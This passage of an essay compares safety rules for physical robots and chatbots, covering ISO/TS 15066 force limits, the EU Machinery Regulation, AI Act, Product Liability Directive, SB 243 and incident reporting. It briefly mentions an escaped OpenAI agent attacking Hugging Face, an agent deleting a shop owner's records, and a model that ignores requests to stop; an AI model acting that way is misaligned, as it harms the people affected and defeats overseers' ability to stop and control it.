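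Comparing the dangers of factory robots and chatbots would take a measure of exposure as well as better counts of harm. Exposure to a factory robot might be measured in the hours people spend working near it, while exposure to a chatbot could be measured in users, conversations or pieces of advice, each of which would give a different rate. There is no obvious way to convert between these units. The harms also differ in severity, so a fair comparison would have to weigh, for example, a lost finger against a drained bank account.

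How a record is written also affects who seems to be at fault. A workplace report describes what the worker was doing just before the accident and often leaves out design decisions made years earlier. The AI Incident Database has fields for the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, so its entry on the kick names Unitree and the amusement park even though nobody has established what went wrong. If workers seem more to blame in factory records and companies in records of AI incidents, the difference comes partly from what the forms record.

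The records also don't count injuries that a machine prevented. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* reports on a study of American workplaces from 2005 to 2011, in which an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. A robot that takes over a dangerous press may prevent several hand injuries and later break someone's arm, but only the broken arm leads to a report. Similarly, there is no report when a chatbot persuades someone to call a doctor.

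## Whether safety rules should depend on a machine having a body

Safety rules, unlike court cases and injury records, apply before harm happens, when a company designs or sells a machine. Their drafters must therefore decide in advance which machines to cover. Most rules for robots apply only to things that move, while newer laws cover software that talks to people or makes decisions about them. If a death caused by a robot's blow is as bad as one caused by software's advice, lawmakers should have a good reason for separate rules.

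### How hard a robot may hit someone

Fences are the traditional protection against industrial robots. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for these robots, also allows people to work beside them without a fence. Its 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for shared workspaces. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, lists three ways to share a space. A worker can guide the robot by hand, sensors can keep it at a safe distance, or the robot can limit its power and force so that a collision does little harm.

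For that last method, ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure on each part of the body to roughly the level at which healthy adults begin to feel pain. A robot may press on someone's chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. The limit is 280 newtons for a brief impact that leaves the person free to recoil.

An engineer needs to turn that force into a speed. The specification's model treats the body part as a spring. Just before impact, the energy available to compress it is ½μv², where v is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other and μ is their reduced mass, explained below. At full compression the spring holds F²/2k, where F is the force and k the stiffness of the body part. Setting the two equal gives the maximum speed:

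v = F/√(μk)

The reduced mass, μ, is always smaller than either of the two masses: 1/μ = 1/(mass of body part) + 1/(mass of robot). The specification defines the robot's mass here as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole load, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load counts as 15 kilograms. The other values below come from ISO/TS 15066.

| | Chest | Hand |
|---|---|---|
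| Effective mass of the body part | 40 kg | 0.6 kg |
| Stiffness (k) | 25,000 N/m | 75,000 N/m |
| Force allowed in a brief impact (F) | 280 N | 280 N |
| Reduced mass with this robot (μ) | 10.9 kg | 0.58 kg |
| Maximum speed (v) | 0.54 m/s | 1.35 m/s |

For the chest, v = 280/√(10.9 × 25,000), or about half a metre per second, the speed of a slow walk. The arm may move faster where it could hit only a hand, because a hand is light and the blow knocks it aside.

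A hand lying flat on a table can't move aside, so the lower limit of 140 newtons applies. Limiting speed isn't enough there, because the motor can keep pushing after the arm stops, as it did in the Michigan die-casting plant in 1984, when the robot stalled against a man's chest. The formula also ignores the robot's shape, so the specification sets separate pressure limits. The specification allows no extra force for brief impacts to the face or skull.

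The 2025 revision replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", according to IDEC, an automation supplier. This makes sense, since even a slow, light arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife. ANSI, the American standards organisation, says the revision also adds a method for testing the maximum force of Class I robots, which face less demanding control requirements than other robots.

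### Robots that need power to stay upright

Cutting the power to a fixed robot arm usually makes it safe, because brakes hold it in place. If an emergency stop cuts the power to a two-legged robot, the robot may fall over, possibly onto the person the stop is meant to protect. ISO 25785-1, a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels.

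The draft was still under committee review in June 2026. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots, including a new edition of the standard for service robots, were all still unpublished. The German standards body DIN lists ISO 25785-1 as a planned European standard too.

ISO 25785-1 will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. The standard would not have applied to the humanoid that kicked a boy at the Urumqi Botanical Garden, however the robot was controlled. The part of ISO 10218 that covers installation also excludes places open to the public, according to ISO (2025). The most developed contact rules therefore protect adults at work but not children at a robot show, who depend on other standards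 or on the organiser's common sense.

### What the Machinery Regulation counts as a machine

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, is binding. It will apply from 20 January 2027, a date the Swedish research institute RISE still gave in its *Webinar* announcement in autumn 2026.

The regulation's main definition of machinery requires at least one moving part and a drive system "other than directly applied human or animal effort". The drive requirement is almost the reverse of personal force. A chatbot has no moving parts, so it isn't machinery. But software sold separately to perform a safety function in a machine, such as detecting people in a robot's path, can count as a safety component.

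The regulation doesn't cover every machine with a body either. It excludes most motor vehicles, household appliances and weapons, many of which come under other laws. It also lets exhibitors at trade fairs and demonstrations show machines that don't meet its requirements, as long as a sign makes this clear. Exhibitors must still take adequate measures to protect people during a demonstration, presumably including keeping children away from a kicking robot.

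Under the new requirements, a self-driving machine must be able to alert a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position, says CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery. Machines must also keep evidence of any intervention in their safety software, according to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*. After an accident, those records could show whether someone had changed the software.

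An outside body must assess six categories of machinery before sale, including safety components that learn from data and change their own behaviour (European Parliament). Several industry associations asked to postpone the AI assessments until at least 24 months after official guidance is complete. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay.

The European Commission can change the list of machines that need special assessment. When it does, it must consider how likely harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it could affect, how long they are exposed and whether they could avoid it. None of these criteria requires a machine to have a body, so regulators could also apply them to a chatbot, although the chance of avoiding harm would be harder to estimate.

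### Rules for software that talks or decides

California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring suicidal users to crisis services. They must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue. New York has required companion chatbots to have a similar crisis procedure since November 2025.

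SB 243 requires a procedure but doesn't limit how often it may fail, so it has no equivalent of the 280-newton limit. But it defines a companion chatbot by what the system does for the user, so a humanoid robot that became a lonely person's confidant would probably count as both a companion chatbot and a machine.

The EU's AI Act mostly classifies AI systems by their use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the Act's main duties, and the postponement has been law since 27 July 2026.

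| Duty under the AI Act | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm | A chatbot that exploits a child's age | 2 February 2025 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI | A companion chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | A program that scores loan applicants | 2 December 2027 |
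| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | An AI safety component in a lift | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, but not companionship. A program that rejects loan applications will therefore face heavier duties than a chatbot that a teenager talks to every night, unless the chatbot falls under another heading. Embodiment can't explain this difference, because neither program has a body.

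The Omnibus also took machinery out of most of the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety body, explains that manufacturers should not normally need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the aim as removing the overlap while keeping an equivalent level of protection. To do this, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. An AI system in a robot will come under a different law from one that scores loans, but the two laws are supposed to be about equally strict.

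### What companies must report

The US federal road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that killed someone or put someone in hospital, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The company must report the crash even if it thinks another driver was entirely to blame.

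From July 2027, SB 243 requires chatbot operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users died. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are suicidal or that the chatbot has become better at noticing them, so it won't show whether the product has become more dangerous.

European law depends less on whether a system causes harm directly. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health or certain other damage. Makers of high-risk systems will have to report these incidents, although this duty can have little effect until the high-risk classification begins to apply. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, have separately had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Orrick's *EU AI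 Act Update* (2026) states that the EU's AI Office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and will receive their incident reports.

A carmaker usually finds out about a serious crash quickly, whereas a chatbot company may never learn that a user has died. But the American crash order applies only once a company has notice of a crash, and legislators could write a similar rule for chatbots. A company that learned of a user's suicide would have to report the death if the user had discussed suicide with the chatbot in, say, the previous 30 days, without anyone first having to decide whether the conversation contributed.

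Many of those reports would describe deaths that would have happened anyway, given how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT. Crash reports have the same weakness, since they include crashes in which someone drove into a stationary automated car. Privacy is a stronger objection, because a chatbot report could reveal what someone said shortly before they died. Regulators could limit that harm by collecting the full conversation only when they open an investigation.

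### One liability law for robots and software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product, alongside robots and electricity, and so makes no such division. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December.

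Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and until it does, injured people normally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, about four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and another twelve countries had draft laws. The directive leaves little room for national variation, but Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to get help with proof.

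The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that have no professional use. A person who develops diagnosed depression because of a chatbot could therefore have a claim without any physical injury. The shop owner whose agent deletes his customer records could not claim, because he uses those records for business. Hugging Face could not claim either, because only natural persons can. An emptied bank account doesn't seem to qualify, because the money is neither damaged property nor lost data.

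Claimants must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. But if someone has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume certain things in the claimant's favour, unless the company proves otherwise:

| If the claimant shows that | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose the evidence | A defect |
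| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

In the earlier example of the warehouse robot with the faulty sensor, a crushed worker could point to an obvious malfunction. The presumption of a defect based on such a malfunction is less useful to the family of a suicidal user, because a chatbot that encourages him may be giving fluent, relevant answers with no visible sign of failure. The family would have to show that such encouragement made the product defective. If they did, the court should presume causation, because suicide is a typical result of that defect. The company would then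 have to show that he would have died anyway, for instance by pointing to a detailed plan he had made before he used the chatbot. In an American court, uncertainty about whether he would have died anyway normally counts against the family.

The directive also says that if a defect and a third party's act together cause an injury, the third party's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. So if a nurse carelessly gives the tenfold dose, the software maker still owes the patient full compensation. If the patient takes the dose himself, a court may reduce or refuse his compensation, but only if he was at fault. The rule applies no matter how many people are in the chain. A company can still argue that its defect was not a cause at all, especially if someone else acted deliberately.

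A chatbot company's best defence may be that advice isn't a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended putting grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that a newspaper containing bad health advice is not a defective product. The preamble to the new directive likewise states that information is not a product.

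A chatbot's answer, like newspaper advice, reaches the reader as words that he decides to act on. But the newspaper's error was in its content, while a chatbot's bad answer comes from software, which the directive expressly covers. A court could reasonably hold the company liable for a design that tends to produce dangerous answers. If courts extended *Krone* to everything a chatbot tells its users, the directive would protect patients connected to a pump much better than patients who follow a chatbot's advice.

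### Measuring force and measuring persuasion

The best argument for special safety rules for machines with bodies is that physical hazards are easier to measure. An inspector can place a sensor in a robot's path and measure the force of impact. There is no accepted unit for how strongly a sentence encourages harm, and a sentence that endangers one user may help another write a novel. Physical safety rules, such as a speed limit for robot arms, also don't restrict anyone's speech.

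Physical machines often have to stop faster than any supervisor could react. Machine-safety standards commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. If a robot takes half a second to detect someone and stop, that person will have moved 0.8 metres closer, so the stop has to be automatic and begin well before they meet. By contrast, Sewell Setzer used Character.AI for ten months, which left far more time for someone to notice, although his therapist didn't know about the app.

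These are good reasons for having force limits, but not for weaker rules for software. Companies can test a chatbot with thousands of scripted conversations and count how often it encourages self-harm. The result is less reliable than a force reading, since real users will say things the testers didn't think of, but it would give regulators a failure rate to limit. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 also reflect a choice, because its drafters had to decide that the onset of pain was an acceptable threshold.

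Some software needs to be stopped quickly too, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agent showed. An automatic limit on what the agent could reach would have helped more than a supervisor reading its records afterwards.

Software can also harm many people at once. Suppose 1.2 million people mention suicide to a chatbot each week, and a faulty update makes it encourage self-harm in one of every 10,000 of them. That would affect 120 people in the first week. A single robot can hit only people within its reach, but a faulty update to a large fleet would create the same danger in many places, so the number of people at risk doesn't clearly distinguish chatbots from robots.

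Separate safety rules for robots and software are harder to defend when both use the same model. Google DeepMind built its Gemini Robotics model, announced in 2025, on Gemini 2.0, which also ran its chatbot. If a shared model learned to ignore a user's request to stop, the chatbot could continue an unwanted conversation and the robot could continue an unwanted movement. In Europe, the AI Office could supervise the chatbot while a national authority supervised the robot, so each might see only some of the reports about the same fault.

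*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to software security, standards and social effects.

### Bodies, severity and the chance to intervene

Lawmakers could decide how strictly to regulate a system based on whether it has a body, how much harm it could do, or whether anyone could realistically stop the harm. The three approaches give different results for familiar products.

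| System | By body | By severity | By chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot arm | Strict | Strict | Strict, because a blow comes too fast |
| Small robot vacuum cleaner | Strict | Light | Strict if it moves without warning |
| Software that advises a patient on doses | Light | Strict | Strict, because he can't check the dose |
| The same software advising a nurse | Light | Strict | Lighter, if she has the time and information to check |
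| Agent that can delete a firm's files | Light | Depends on the files and backups | Strict, unless someone must approve each deletion |

A rule based on bodies would be stricter on the vacuum cleaner than on the dosing software, even though the software can do more serious harm. A rule based on the severity of possible harm works better, and European law already applies one to some software that only gives advice. Under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions goes into the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, even if a doctor makes the final choice.

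But rules based on severity alone would cover too many products. A general chatbot could contribute to someone's death, and so could a map or a cookery book. Regulators also need to consider how likely the harm is, as the Commission must when it ranks machines. If a product has hundreds of millions of users, even a very small risk per conversation can add up to many deaths.

A test based on whether someone has a chance to intervene explains why the nurse and the patient need different protection. It also comes closest to explaining why direct harm seems worse, since the victim has no opportunity to refuse. But it is the easiest test for a company to game. Uber could point to Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel, and a software company can add a confirmation button. The rule would therefore have to require that the person has accurate information, enough time and the power to stop the system.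 It would also have to account for the severity of the possible harm, or it would regulate the vacuum cleaner like the factory arm.

A sensible rule would base the amount of protection a product needs on how severe and how likely the harm is. Whether a person or an automatic safeguard should provide that protection would depend on the chance to intervene. Whether the product has a body would still determine which tests make sense, since a test that measures physical force can't be applied to a chatbot.

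China's proposals for humanoid robots combine physical and emotional safety. In August, Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) described a draft plan for standards covering both safety and ethics by 2028. On 2 December, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reported that the industry ministry was seeking comments on plans for mandatory standards. Some would deal with mechanical and electrical safety. Another would require a humanoid to keep reminding users that it is a robot, get confirmation before intimate physical contact and provide a single control for switching off its emotional mode. That standard would also forbid the robot to encourage emotional dependence.

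These are only plans, but they account for injuries a robot could cause by what it tells someone as well as by hitting them. The rule on dependence would be too narrow if it applied only to humanoids, because a phone app can speak the same words in the same voice. If experiments showed that people grow more attached to humanoids than to apps, that would justify stricter limits for humanoids, but not exempting apps.
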